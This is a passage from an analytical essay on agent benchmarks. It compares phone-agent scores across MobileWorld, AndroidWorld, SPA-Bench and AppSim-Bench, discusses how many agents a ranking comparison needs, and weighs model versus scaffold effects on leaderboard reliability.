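Scores on the screen-only tasks have risen quickly. In July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reported scores of 82.1% for its own agent, 73.2% for Seed 2.1 Pro and 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 increased Qwen-UI-Agent's score to 85.5%. However, the same group at Alibaba built both Qwen-UI-Agent and MobileWorld, and trained the agent in a sandbox built on MobileWorld's environment, so familiarity with the apps may explain part of its lead.

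### Longer tasks or different apps

MobileWorld's tasks take an average of 27.8 steps, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. A simple calculation shows how much the extra length could matter. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step. If it completes a share s of the shorter tasks, then:

expected share of the longer tasks = s^(27.8 / 14.3), or about s^1.94

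Even if the apps were equally difficult, an agent that completes 90% of AndroidWorld tasks would complete about 81% of MobileWorld tasks, and one that completes 70% would complete about 50%.

The table shows the result of this formula for eight agents that have scores on both AndroidWorld and MobileWorld's screen-only tasks. *Trace2World* (2026) gives both scores for five of them. For the other three, the MobileWorld scores come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. Their AndroidWorld scores come from *HyMobileAgent* (2026) for UI-Venus-1.5 and Seed 2.0 Pro, and from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* for GUI-Owl.

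| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Expected from length alone | Rank, AndroidWorld → MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.0% | 62.3% | 66% | 1 → 3 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 80.2% | 65.8% | 65% | 2 → 1 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 17.1% | 61% | 3 → 8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 63.2% | 52% | 4 → 2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 27.5% | 51% | 5 → 5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3% | 43.9% | 49% | 6 → 4 |
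| Trace2World's agent | 63.2% | 27.4% | 41% | 7 → 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.8% | 18.5% | 34% | 8 → 7 |

For Qwen3.7-Plus, UI-Venus-2 and GUI-Owl, length alone predicts the MobileWorld score to within about five points. Seed 2.0 Pro scored higher than predicted. The other four scored much lower, so something else must have lowered their scores, perhaps switching between apps, the unfamiliar apps themselves, or both.

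The formula is only a rough guide, because the step counts come from runs with GPT-5 and cover all 201 tasks, and real agents can recover from some mistakes. Still, it shows that a drop of 15 to 20 points for a strong agent is not evidence that the new apps are harder to use.

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.52, well below the 0.96 between English and Chinese tasks in SPA-Bench. Most of the disagreement comes from one agent, UI-Venus-1.5. The correlation among the other seven agents is 0.86.

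UI-Venus-1.5 leads Seed 2.0 Pro by 6.1 points on AndroidWorld, or about seven tasks, but trails it by 46.1 points on MobileWorld. By the earlier formula, Seed moves ahead once MobileWorld's tasks make up 12% of the mixture. The scores come from different papers, which may have used different scaffolds, but a 46-point gap is too large to be mostly chance. UI-Venus-2, a later model from the same family, scored only 14 points lower on MobileWorld than on AndroidWorld, so the weakness was not permanent.

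The other ranking changes are less certain. Qwen3.7-Plus leads UI-Venus-2 by about one task on AndroidWorld and trails it by about four on MobileWorld, and random variation could easily produce both differences.

### Harder tasks in familiar apps

If new apps were the main cause of the drop, agents should do much better on hard tasks in AndroidWorld's own apps. VenusBench-Mobile comes close to testing this. Gong and colleagues kept all 20 of those apps, added seven open-source ones and wrote 149 new tasks. Success rates averaged around 50 percentage points lower than on AndroidWorld. The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B locating on-screen elements, completed 36.9% of the tasks.

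The tasks are based on what a user might want, and many are deliberately awkward. In one, the user asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four, and the agent should notice the conflict and ask what to do. In others, the agent has to draw the letter A on the screen, or find an app with a blue icon and no search bar on its main screen. The nine agents averaged 4.2% on drawing and similar visual work, and 2.5% on tasks that required watching the screen for new information, such as incoming messages.

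Four of the models also appear in Kong and colleagues' results for the screen-only part of MobileWorld, and their scores on the two benchmarks are very similar.

| Model | VenusBench-Mobile (mostly AndroidWorld's apps) | MobileWorld (new kinds of app) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-72B | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.7% | 9.4% |

GUI-Owl-7B completed about 60% of AndroidWorld's tasks when *AndroidFlux* re-ran it. It scored only about 7% on two harder benchmarks, MobileWorld and VenusBench-Mobile, even though VenusBench-Mobile mostly kept AndroidWorld's apps. A drop this large therefore doesn't require new kinds of app. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from MobileWorld's apps, because VenusBench-Mobile's tasks are hard in their own ways and some may take place in the seven apps it added.

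### Commercial apps on real phones

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* provides the broadest comparison between open-source and commercial apps, scoring ten models on three benchmarks. MobileWorld runs in simulation. MobileWorld-Real uses Chinese apps with live accounts and content, and nearly half of its tasks are labeled "hard". AndroidDaily covers common everyday tasks, also on real phones.

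| Model | MobileWorld (screen-only) | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | 65.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
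| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 17.1% | 33.0% | 61.7% |

All ten models scored higher on AndroidDaily than on MobileWorld, and all but GUI-Owl also scored higher on MobileWorld-Real than on MobileWorld. Most of these models therefore did better in commercial apps, despite the pop-ups and changing content, than in open-source apps. The tasks and scoring methods also differ, so these results don't show that commercial apps are easier to use. On MobileWorld-Real, five language-model judges vote on each run, and their verdicts matched those of human experts in 92.8% of a sample.

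MobileWorld has a rank correlation of 0.85 with MobileWorld-Real and 0.84 with AndroidDaily. MobileWorld-Real and AndroidDaily, which both use real phones, have a rank correlation of 0.99 with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the most, from seventh place on MobileWorld to fourth on the other two. It trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by 4.2 points on MobileWorld and leads it by 13.5 on MobileWorld-Real. This 17.7-point change is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the benchmark. But with 45 pairs of models, a few large changes are likely to appear by chance.

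The correlation of 0.99 may overstate how similar tests with commercial apps are. GELab-Zero-4B, a small model which is not in the table, scored 73.4% on AndroidDaily and 31.3% on MobileWorld-Real. It beats Kimi K2.6 by 5.8 points on AndroidDaily but trails it by 31.3 points on MobileWorld-Real. GELab-Zero comes from StepFun, the company that introduced AndroidDaily, and may be unusually well suited to that benchmark's tasks.

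Results were much lower on a third set of tasks, HyMobileWorld, which also uses real phones and Chinese apps, with a strict pass or fail for each task. *HyMobileAgent*'s own agent completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld and 42.0% of HyMobileWorld. On HyMobileWorld's tasks, UI-Venus-1.5 completed 9.7% and Seed 2.0 Pro 44.7%, the same reversal as on MobileWorld. UI-Venus-1.5 also did badly in MobileWorld's open-source apps, so commercial apps cannot be the only reason for its low score here.

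UI-Venus-1.5 scored 9.7%, 33.0% and 61.7% on three tests that all used real phones. Knowing that a benchmark includes commercial apps gives little idea of how hard it is.

Isolating the effect of a real app requires giving an agent the same task in the app and in a controlled copy. *Trace2World* did this with 100 tasks, matching the goals, starting conditions and action limits. Its trained agent got the same result in both versions 85.0% of the time, succeeded only in the copy 10.7% of the time, and succeeded only in the real app about 4% of the time. Its success rate was therefore roughly six points lower in the real apps, a much smaller gap than the drops between benchmarks. This estimate covers one agent and leaves out actions that can't be undone, and the copies were close imitations built from recordings of the real apps.

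### Apps that turn agents away

Some companies do not want agents in their apps. In December 2025, ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant became available on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. According to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, users who tried to run WeChat through the assistant saw a warning about an abnormal login environment and were then logged out. Two major banking apps reportedly blocked the assistant too. Caixin Global (2025) listed the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay among those that reportedly barred or restricted the phone's users. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking any targeted action, and a WeChat representative suggested that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls.

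ByteDance later gave app developers a formal way to refuse, through permissions they can set for a whole app, a page or an action. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* reports that 151 apps had declined by mid-October 2026. Of these, 65 belonged to Tencent and its affiliates and 23 to Alibaba. The list also included apps from the country's three largest telecom operators and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Users can still open these apps by hand, but the assistant will not operate them.

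The list grew to 166 apps within about a week, according to *豆包手机助手拒绝清单增至166款，金融类应用改直接限制操作能力* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The additions included the ride-hailing app Didi. The assistant also began restricting its own use of financial apps in general, without waiting for each bank to refuse.

An app's refusal can affect one agent and not another, which makes it an extreme form of agent-by-condition interaction. Two assistants with the same base model could score equally on a benchmark, yet only one might have permission to use WeChat. Permission can also change overnight with no change to the agent. According to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, during the 30-day notice period before the list took effect, Doubao could operate only system apps, apps from ZTE and ByteDance, and a few others whose developers had agreed. For that month, a benchmark limited to system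 apps and the assistant developer's own apps would have matched Doubao's actual use quite well.

Benchmarks with commercial apps can miss how often those apps block agents because of how they calculate success rates. In MobileWorld-Real, judges sort each run into success, failure or environment error. Expired logins, CAPTCHAs and unavailable services can count as environment errors, which MobileWorld-Real reports separately and excludes from the success rate. This is reasonable for comparing base models, since a model shouldn't lose points because a server was down. But if apps block an agent in 10 of 100 tasks and it completes 81 of the other 90, its reported success rate is 90%, even though it completed only 81% of what a user would have asked for.

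## How many agents a comparison needs

A company choosing between three assistants can test just those three, as long as it uses enough tasks. A study needs a larger agent pool (the set of agents it compares) to find out whether a benchmark ranks agents well, for example whether its English ranking would hold in Chinese. This is because researchers have to compare two orderings of the same agents, and each agent is only one observation.

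Small pools, which Chen and colleagues criticised in SPA-Bench, also occur outside phone benchmarks. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that 39.5% of coding benchmarks from 2024 tested fewer than five language models. Pools grew in 2025, when 64.2% of the benchmarks tested between five and twenty models.

### Agreement by chance

A test without ads and a test with ads might both rank three agents in the order A, B, C. There are only six ways to order three agents, so a random ordering would match the first test's ranking one time in six.

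Such accidents are rarer with more agents. If two orderings of k agents are unrelated, their rank correlation averages zero, with a standard error of 1/√(k − 1). The table shows how quickly chance agreement declines as k grows.

| Agents | Possible orderings | Chance of an exact match | Chance of a correlation of 0.8 or more | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.71 |
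| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 0.41 |
| 11 | 39.9 million | almost zero | under 0.5% | 0.32 |

With four agents, a correlation of 0.8 sounds impressive, but unrelated orderings reach it as often as they match exactly with three.

Two agent benchmarks are seldom unrelated, because a better base model helps with most tasks. Researchers therefore usually want to know whether the agreement is strong or only moderate, which takes more agents than ruling out chance. The standard error also shrinks slowly, from 0.33 with ten agents to half that with 37.

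### What three agents would have hidden

With a small pool of agents, a comparison can easily miss a change in ranking. Among SPA-Bench's seven GPT-4o agents, T3A swaps places with MobileAgentV2 between the English and Chinese tasks, and MobileAgent swaps with AppAgent. The other three keep their ranks.

If Chen and colleagues had tested only three of the seven agents, they could have picked any of 35 trios. T3A and MobileAgentV2 swap places between the two languages, and so do MobileAgent and AppAgent. Each pair appears together in five trios, and those ten trios would have shown a correlation of 0.5. The other 25 trios (71%) include neither pair, so they would have shown perfect agreement between the languages. No trio could have produced the 0.93 correlation found for all seven agents.

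Sixteen of the 35 possible pools of four agents would have hidden both swaps, as would 4 of the 21 pools of five. Any pool of six would have revealed at least one swap.

Perfect agreement in a trio is still some evidence that the orderings are related, since it occurs in 71% of these trios, compared with 17% for unrelated orderings. But it would barely help to distinguish a correlation of 0.93 from one of 0.8.

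Either swap could still be due to chance. Adding agents would not reduce the uncertainty about a particular pair, which depends on the number of tasks.

### How weak agents flatter a benchmark

Adding SPA-Bench's four weakest agents to the other seven raises the correlation between the English and Chinese rankings from 0.93 to 0.96, even though the order of those four changed more between languages. Two pairs among them swapped places, so the correlation for the four alone is only 0.6.

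The wide gap between these four and the other seven can produce a high correlation almost by itself. If the Chinese results had kept the two groups apart but shuffled the agents within each group at random, the correlation across all eleven agents would still have averaged 0.70.

A more recent test included more agents, and fewer of them scored near zero. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 agents on 557 tasks in working copies of nine Chinese and eight English apps, including WeChat, Amazon and Spotify. The rank correlation between the agents' scores on the Chinese and English apps, calculated from the paper's results, is 0.79. Qwen-3.6-Flash ranked seventh on the Chinese apps and 15th on the English ones.

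The agreement comes mostly from the top and bottom of the table. The same four models lead in both sets of apps, and the same three agents finish last. The nine agents ranked fifth to 13th in the English apps scored between 21.9% and 29.6% there, and their order in the Chinese apps was almost unrelated to their English order (a correlation of about 0.1). Chance explains some of this mismatch, since each English score has a standard error of two to three points. Even so, the English ranking would have been very little help in choosing among those nine for use in Chinese apps.

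### The advice to use at least ten

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 200 language models on over 40 benchmarks and tested how agreement between benchmarks changed with the subset of models used. With small subsets, the correlation between two benchmarks had a standard deviation of almost 0.25 across subsets. For two well-known chatbot tests, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, Kendall's tau ranged from about 0.65 (moderate agreement) to about 0.99 (nearly perfect agreement), depending on the models included.

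Agreement between benchmarks was also lower for models with neighbouring ranks than for models picked at random. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, picked at random from the full range of ability. Following this advice alone reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. It fell to 0.10 when they also compared a new benchmark with the combined ranking from several established ones and judged its correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve, rather than a fixed cut-off.

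Sampling the full range of ability also brings in the easy pairs that inflate the correlation in SPA-Bench. Perlitz and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting agreement within groups of five, ten and twenty neighbouring models. Doing this for AppSim-Bench would show how much the rankings disagree in the middle of the table, which the overall figure of 0.79 hides.

Ten agents is a minimum, and somewhat larger pools still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) followed the advice by running fifteen models through nine automated tests of persuasiveness. Seven different models came first on at least one test. The eight tests that gave consistent results had an average correlation of 0.25 with one another. With fifteen models, the standard error is about 0.27, so a correlation of 0.25 between any two tests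 could easily be chance. Dementaviciute and colleagues consider fifteen models enough for the modest goal of telling strong agreement from little or none.

### A six-model ranking that happened to hold

A ranking can stay the same when conditions change simply because no two of its members were close enough to swap places. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined this in tests where people choose the better of two language models' answers. It varied whether the judges were experts or ordinary crowd workers.

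The two groups of judges chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, yet both ranked the six models in the same order. A second dataset, with six other models, gave the same result.

Jha then calculated how lucky this was. When the judge was switched, the change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than three points, and the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed place 28% of the time. That chance rises to 86% with ten models spread evenly over the same range of scores, and to 99.97% with twenty.

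These percentages are strict, because a single displaced model counts as a change. By a rough calculation, the two groups of judges would still produce twenty-model rankings of this kind with a correlation of about 0.95. Jha's projection also assumes that the change of judges affects each model independently, and six models are too few to test that properly.

The same calculation works for SPA-Bench. From English to Chinese, the gap between a pair of GPT-4o agents changes with a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because of chance. In English, five of the six gaps between agents ranked next to each other are smaller than six points. With a standard deviation of nine points, about two of these six pairs should swap places, and two did. If Chen and colleagues had tested only M3A, SeeAct and AutoDroid, whose scores are further apart, the order would have stayed the same and the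 benchmark would have looked more stable.

### What the larger pool in SPA-Bench revealed

A larger pool can also include kinds of agent that a smaller one leaves out. On SPA-Bench's 300 single-app tasks, the seven GPT-4o agents completed 25.7% (AutoDroid) to 54.4%. The four agents with specially trained models completed 1.0% to 3.7% (OdysseyAgent), despite their high scores on recorded screens.

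None of the four trained agents completed any of the 40 tasks that involved several apps, although OdysseyAgent was designed for such tasks. They were also poor at detecting when a task was finished. On the English single-app tasks, OdysseyAgent never declared a task finished and always ran out of steps. Auto-UI and CogAgent sometimes declared success, but they were wrong every time. M3A declared success on 85% of tasks and was wrong in about a quarter of those cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on fixed sets of screens left the specialised agents unable to recover after a mistake.

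The comparison cannot show whether training caused the weaker group's lower performance, because the base model and the agent design changed together. All seven agents in the stronger group used GPT-4o, while the four in the weaker group used their own open-source models. The stronger group might have done better because of GPT-4o or because of its scaffolds. Adding ten more agents of the same two kinds would not have separated these explanations. That would require running one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold.

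*AndroidFlux* makes such a comparison on 104 AndroidWorld tasks. Gemini Flash 3.0, a general-purpose model, completed 46.2% of them with a simple prompt and 79.8% in the MobileRun scaffold. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a smaller model trained to operate screens, completed 62.5%. GUI-Owl beat Gemini by 16 points or lost to it by 17, depending on how Gemini was run. The simple prompt was written for a different model, which may have put Gemini at a disadvantage.

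Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, tested eight models in 126 versions of a scaffold on 55 desktop tasks. In one comparison, they changed only the set of commands a model uses to control the computer. With a single general command, Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 81.6 points out of 100 and Kimi K3 averaged 32.7. With separate commands for clicking, typing and dragging, Qwen fell to 28.9 and Kimi rose to 87.7.

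Some of these failures had little to do with operating a computer. In one task, Qwen had to insert a sound file into a presentation, and it succeeded with the general command. With the separate commands, it put brackets around the coordinates of its first click, the software rejected the format three times, and the run ended before Qwen had done anything. Zhao and colleagues ran each version only once, but changes of more than 50 points in opposite directions are too large to be mostly chance. A study with one scaffold could have ranked either model first, depending on the scaffold.

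### Specially trained agents in 2026

The specially trained agents of 2026 no longer all score below general-purpose models. On MobileWorld's screen-only tasks, their scores in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* range from 17.1% for UI-Venus-1.5 to 82.1% for Qwen-UI-Agent. MAI-UI-235B, also specially trained and much larger than Qwen-UI-Agent, scored 39.7%. General-purpose models have a narrower range, from 55.6% to 74.4%, the score *Trace2World* gives for Kimi K3.

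Trained agents are also competitive on AndroidWorld. *HyMobileAgent* reports 82.6% for its own model, compared with 80.2% for Gemini 3.1 and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

AppSim-Bench gives the opposite impression. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, completing 50.3% of tasks, while the best of the four trained agents, MobileAgent-v3.5, completed 31.4% and tied for eighth. The other three completed between 9.9% and 22.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that special training does not close the gap with the best general-purpose models. This holds for the four trained agents they tested, but they did not test Qwen-UI-Agent or HyMobileAgent.

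The high scores also call for some caution because they come from the teams that built the agents and, for MobileWorld, the benchmark. On OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark from another group, Qwen-UI-Agent completed 79.5% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.5 (78.7%) but fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 (83.4%).

A study that includes only one trained agent could reach almost any conclusion about trained agents in general. On MobileWorld, the scores of trained models span 65 points, more than three times the span among general-purpose models. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 only with UI-Venus-1.5 would suggest that special training isn't worth pursuing, while comparing it only with Qwen-UI-Agent would suggest that training is the best way to build a phone agent.

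## Agents that share a model or a scaffold

Agents in the same comparison often share a base model or a scaffold. If ads cause GPT-4o to make mistakes, they will probably hurt all seven SPA-Bench agents that run on it. A pool of eleven agents can therefore provide much less evidence about agents in general than its size suggests. How much less depends partly on whether an agent's results come mainly from its model or its scaffold, and the findings of two large analyses from late 2026 seem to conflict on this.

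### What another variant adds

Suppose a researcher measures how many points ads cost each of k agents and averages the losses to estimate the cost for agents in general. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two agents in the study, which is the share of the variation in losses that comes from what those agents have in common. The average is then only as precise as one from a smaller number of unrelated agents:

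effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0, all k agents count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. Five variants correlated at 0.9 count as 5/4.6, or about 1.1. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a hundred such variants would count as about 1.1.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a case in which testing seven models was no more informative than testing one. The agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself, so all seven models submitted identical data in every run. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, average accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

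A shared name or model only roughly indicates how closely two agents' results correlate. In SPA-Bench, MobileAgent and its successor MobileAgentV2 both ran on GPT-4o, but MobileAgent did much worse on Chinese tasks than on English ones, while MobileAgentV2 did no worse.

Agents from different teams can also solve nearly the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The two leading agents each solved 396 tasks, including 378 that both solved. In a typical pair from the 16 strongest agents, the better agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the other solved. If its successes had been spread at random, the figure would have been 77.4%.

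### Which variants count as separate agents

Chen and colleagues count agents that differ only in their base model as one agent. They do not merge agents that share a base model but differ in other ways, so the seven GPT-4o agents in SPA-Bench count as seven.

On AndroidWorld, replacing M3A's model lowered its score about as much as removing parts of its scaffold did. Under the rule, M3A is still the same agent after the model change but becomes a different agent after the scaffold change.

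Comparing variants of the same agent is the right way to test one component. M3A and M3A-Simple used the same model, so the 11-point gap between them can be attributed to the guidelines and the look back at the previous screen. Comparing M3A with an unrelated agent could not isolate the effect of those parts.

The correlation between variants makes them poor evidence about agents in general, but it also makes such a test more precise. If two scores each have variance v and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference between the scores has variance 2v(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance for uncorrelated scores, so the researcher needs only a tenth as many tasks for the same precision.

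### Ranking agents and ranking models

In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues published an analysis of how stable a leaderboard's ranking would be under different tasks or scaffolds. They used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972. In an exam, for example, a student's essay mark depends on the student's ability, the question and the marker. The theory splits the variation in marks among these causes, then predicts how stable the ranking of students would be with new questions or markers. Hardy and colleagues treat models as the students, tasks as the questions and scaffolds as the markers.

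Their method divides the variation in results into these parts:

| Symbol | Source of variation |
|---|---|
| M | some models are better than others overall |
| S | some scaffolds are better than others overall |
| MS | some models do better in particular scaffolds |
| MT | some models do better on particular tasks |
| ST | some scaffolds do better on particular tasks |
| E | chance and anything else |

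With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of base models is:

model reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + E/(s × t))

This is the full form of the earlier simplified formula, and it also ranges from 0 to 1. S does not appear because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their ranking.

The formula is different for ranking complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold:

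agent reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t)

A model that suits its scaffold makes a better agent, so MS, which was a source of error in the first formula, now counts as part of what the test is meant to measure.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 22 benchmarks. Their main results cover nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents on coding, web browsing, customer service and other work. These nine include 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. A leaderboard that helps people choose an agent can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

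Adding tasks would not fix this, because it leaves MS/s unchanged. Even with unlimited similar tasks, model reliability would rise by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree about the order of the same models on the same tasks:

scaffold agreement = (M + MT/t) / (M + MT/t + MS + E/t)

Agreement ranged from 0.151 on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. If models' abilities follow a bell curve, a change of scaffold would swap the order of about 45% of pairs of models on Online-Mind2Web and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings.

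These estimates rest on only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models appear in 14 model-scaffold combinations, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, or from almost no agreement to moderate agreement.

### Where models and scaffolds cross

A month later, Bulut (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Model or Scaffold?*. Bulut treated an agent's ability as the sum of three parts: one for its model, one for its scaffold, and one for how that particular pair works together. Bulut then estimated how much each part contributes to the differences between agents.

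If a model runs in only one scaffold, and no other model uses that scaffold, nobody can separate their effects on the score. Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench Verified data, 93 appear in a single scaffold. Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, which left 35 of the 166 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds.

In this smaller set, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. In the full set, the scaffold's share was 38%, but Bulut considers that figure hard to trust. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, many more of the models were run with several scaffolds, and vice versa. Across all 143 runs, the model accounted for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%.

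Models also mostly kept their order across scaffolds. In 15 comparisons on SWE-bench, two models were each run in the same two scaffolds. Their order reversed in only two of these comparisons, both with small gaps. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated each model's strength without using any runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. For 25 models, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' actual ability in Terminus 2.

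The SWE-bench shares are imprecise, with intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The Terminal-Bench shares are much more precise, with intervals of 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold. Teams submitted many of the runs themselves and chose the model and scaffold together, so a strong team using a strong model could make either the model or the scaffold look better than it is.

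### Why the two analyses differ

Bulut's shares describe where the differences between existing agents come from, while Hardy and colleagues' model reliability predicts how well a ranking from one test would hold up in other scaffolds. The two analyses agree on complete agents, since Bulut also found a reliability of 0.99 for ranking them on SWE-bench.

The measures can be compared because both analyses estimate variances in log-odds, a scale on which a 50% success rate is zero. The first column below combines the variances that Hardy and colleagues estimated across all nine benchmarks. The last two rows are calculated from the variances, assuming an unlimited number of tasks.

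| | Nine benchmarks (Hardy and colleagues) | SWE-bench, crossed runs (Bulut) | Terminal-Bench, all runs (Bulut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from models | 0.88 | 5.11 | 2.40 |
| Variance from scaffolds | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Variance from pairs | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Model's share | 36% | 81% | 88% |
| Scaffold agreement | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Model pairs that would swap | 27% | 11% | 9% |

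The 11% swap rate is consistent with Bulut's own count of two reversals in 15, or about 13%. Using a common scale reduces the contrast but does not eliminate it, so the data must differ too.

The studies differ most in how widely their models vary. Bulut's SWE-bench runs span three years, with success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%. Hardy and colleagues studied a pool of leading models and counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, which adds near-duplicates. They note that a tightly clustered pool lowers reliability however good the benchmark is. With the same pair variance, their scaffold agreement would have been 0.85 instead of 0.67 if their models had varied as much as those on Terminal-Bench, and 0.92 if they had varied as much as those in the SWE-bench runs.

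Liu and colleagues show the same effect within SWE-bench. Internal consistency, a related measure of reliability, is 0.994 across all 134 agents in their data but only 0.475 among the top ten. A statistical test could not separate the two agents in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty.

The scaffolds also differ. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard typically pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and these designs may suit different models. Bulut's scaffolds all served one kind of work at a time. But the scaffold variance in the first column is very uncertain, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The table is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models on those nine benchmarks.

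Someone choosing between an old model and a much newer one can probably trust a ranking from a single scaffold. For two leading models with similar scores, the lower figures are the better guide.

### The best scaffold can depend on the model

Liu and colleagues used much of the same SWE-bench data as Bulut but emphasised how much scaffolds matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the top thirty. In six of nine tests, the gap between two scaffolds changed significantly with the model.

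Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a larger share of tasks than GPT-4o in each of two scaffolds, which is compatible with Bulut's finding that models seldom swap places. The better scaffold depended on the model, however. Claude solved about 53% of tasks in a scaffold from the software company EPAM and about 50% in another called Agentless, the second figure being calculated from the two papers' figures. GPT-4o solved 26% in EPAM's scaffold and at least 38% in Agentless.

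Some of the variation is between entries that list the same scaffold and model. EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears three times on the leaderboard, with 198, 277 and 314 tasks solved. The entries have different dates, so the scaffold itself probably changed.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) avoids that problem with a controlled experiment, running five models in the same three scaffolds on 139 assistant tasks, three times each. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a full plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

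On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Among the Claude models, Opus gained the most from the two structured designs, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The size of that gain is uncertain because the 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault interrupted, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, so its results reflect the tools as well as the design.

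Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that comes with four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each combination of model and scaffold was run only once on 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

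### Models trained for particular scaffolds

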